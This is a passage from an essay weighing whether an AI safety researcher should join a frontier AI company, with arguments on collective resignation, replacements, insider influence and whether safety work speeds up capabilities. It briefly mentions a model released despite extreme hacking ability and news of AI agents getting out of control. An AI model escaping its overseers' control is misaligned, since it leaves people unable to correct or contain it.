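The standard reply to the argument from policy is that one person's choice doesn't set the policy for the rest. Everyone would be right to prefer the outcome in the last row to the one in the first, but a person who resigns because she wants everyone to resign produces the outcome in the second row if nobody follows her.

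The reply is weaker when her choice influences what other people choose. Resigning alone loses 4 units and a slowdown gains 600, so she should resign if doing so raises the chance of a slowdown by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If she could add 3 units at the evaluator, an increase of 0.2 points would be enough. A follower of evidential decision theory would also count her resignation as evidence that people who think like her will resign.

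The table also shows that the best policy may differ from person to person. The group does best when 40 people leave and 60 stay, the same split the portfolio approach would give. Asking "What if everyone did that?" is misleading when nobody wants everyone to do the same thing.

The 40 could act together if each promised to resign only if 39 others did, so nobody would risk leaving alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* recommends organising staff within and across companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a risky kind of model before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's whether they would strike to stop it. If both groups promised to strike, neither company would need to fear being overtaken by the other. Other companies could still build the model, and the post concedes that such a deal might be on the edge of what the law allows.

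Alexander objects to SURA mainly because it could ruin the fallback plan. As Mowshowitz summarises his argument, people should work for a global pause, but a pause probably won't happen, and then they will need companies full of people who take alignment seriously.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how likely a good outcome is without a pause. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that mass resignations would raise the chance of a pause to 15%, but cut the chance of a good outcome without one by a tenth of its value. If the chance of a good outcome without a pause starts at 50%, the resignations lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 54% to 52%. If it starts at 10%, they raise the overall chance from 18% to 21%. People who think the companies will almost certainly fail to align their systems therefore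 have much more reason to favour resignations.

Mowshowitz thinks that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Despite their argument, he and Alexander both support a global pause.

### How good the replacement is

Astral Codex Ten values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and calls them nearly irreplaceable. If that is right, an AI company would struggle to replace a leading scientist, so that scientist can't excuse a harmful job by saying somebody else would do it. Junior safety jobs are different, because many more trained beginners seem to want them than there are openings.

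It is harder to know whether the replacement would care less. Marks says that concern about extinction is widespread at AI companies and increases with seniority. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. With so many worried employees, the next candidate for a safety job may be nearly as worried as the researcher. Critics who won't apply make a less concerned replacement more likely, so a boycott would strengthen each critic's argument for accepting a job.

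None of this measures what replacements do. Employers know who the runner-up was for each post, and could compare how the runners-up and the people they hired later behaved. The researcher can at least ask her prospective manager whether the company would leave the post empty if she declined.

### How much influence insiders have

The companies sometimes slow down. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But the safety testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated incidents, partly in response to the growing concern that had produced the July letter. This is some evidence that staff have more influence when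 they act together.

Other evidence is discouraging. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers. It cited a breach of trust, but Wiblin thought the reasons it gave the researchers looked like pretexts. Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight to change the culture, but found that events were moving too fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

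Huxiu summarises interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them. They lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened and promised to change but didn't act. People who leave are more likely to have failed to change things, so their accounts probably understate what insiders can do, while people who stay have reasons to overstate it. A record of staff objections and the decision that followed each would be better evidence than either group's impressions.

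Quitting can also have influence. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, people viewed Coxon's post more than 170 million times. Within days, leaders of rival companies agreed that it was time to slow down. But other researchers who had resigned with similar warnings, including William Saunders in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, had attracted much less attention. Coxon's warning came after months of news about AI agents getting out of control, so his success is a poor guide to what the next resignation would achieve. The leaders' agreement also does not guarantee a slowdown, and OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

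The researcher has only a job offer, and nobody will report it if she turns it down. She would have to take the job before she could influence anyone by resigning. One of the anonymous experts warned that people who join AI companies can gradually adopt their colleagues' views without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them before. To guard against this, she could write down now what would make her leave and give the list to a friend outside the company. She should also read the contract, because some companies have asked departing staff to promise not to criticise them as a condition of keeping shares they had already earned. Such a promise would remove much of the value of leaving.

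### How far safety work speeds up development

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Critics can reply that if the two improve together, some of a safety team's work will also make the company's models more useful and easier to sell.

The anonymous experts drew different conclusions. One thought that aligning a language model made it more useful without giving it the deeper understanding of the world that makes AI dangerous. Another pointed out that even an improvement in safety alone could do harm if it hid signs of later problems or encouraged a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

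Nobody seems to have measured how much safety research speeds up the development of advanced AI, but even a tiny effect could matter. Suppose a year of the researcher's work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and each month of delay in building advanced AI would lower it by 0.5 percentage points. Her work would then do more harm than good if it brought advanced AI forward by more than an hour and a half. Under the marginal rule, only the speed-up beyond what her replacement would cause counts, so this harm would not count against her taking the job if both would speed up development equally.

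The kind of job matters too. A test can slow a company down by making it delay a release, while a method that makes its agents more reliable probably speeds it up. So someone can reasonably accept one safety job at a company and refuse another.

### What agreement on the facts would leave open

Some people would refuse the job even if they accepted the researcher's estimate that it would do 2 units of harm with her in it and 6 without her. They think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if refusing makes the outcome worse, so better evidence about her replacement can't settle whether they are right. Mowshowitz calls building it "deontologically evil", which means wrong regardless of the results.

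People who think it is wrong to help these companies still have to decide what counts as helping. An outside evaluator's approval can reassure a company's customers, and the company can use an academic's published method in its next model. Forbidding every such contribution would rule out most AI safety research, so people who object only to working for the company need a reason to treat employment differently.

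People could also agree about the risk but disagree about who may impose it. Bengio thinks no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Someone else might accept a small risk in return for faster medical progress. A third person might think a 10% risk outrageous and still join a company to reduce it to 9%. She can agree with Bengio that the company shouldn't be taking the risk, and disagree only about whether she may work there while it does.

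The argument from policy would also remain. Two people could agree that nobody would follow the researcher if she refused, and that everyone would be better off if all 100 refused. One would tell her to take the job because her refusal would achieve nothing, while the other would tell her to refuse because she shouldn't rely on others to take a stand that she wants taken but won't take herself.
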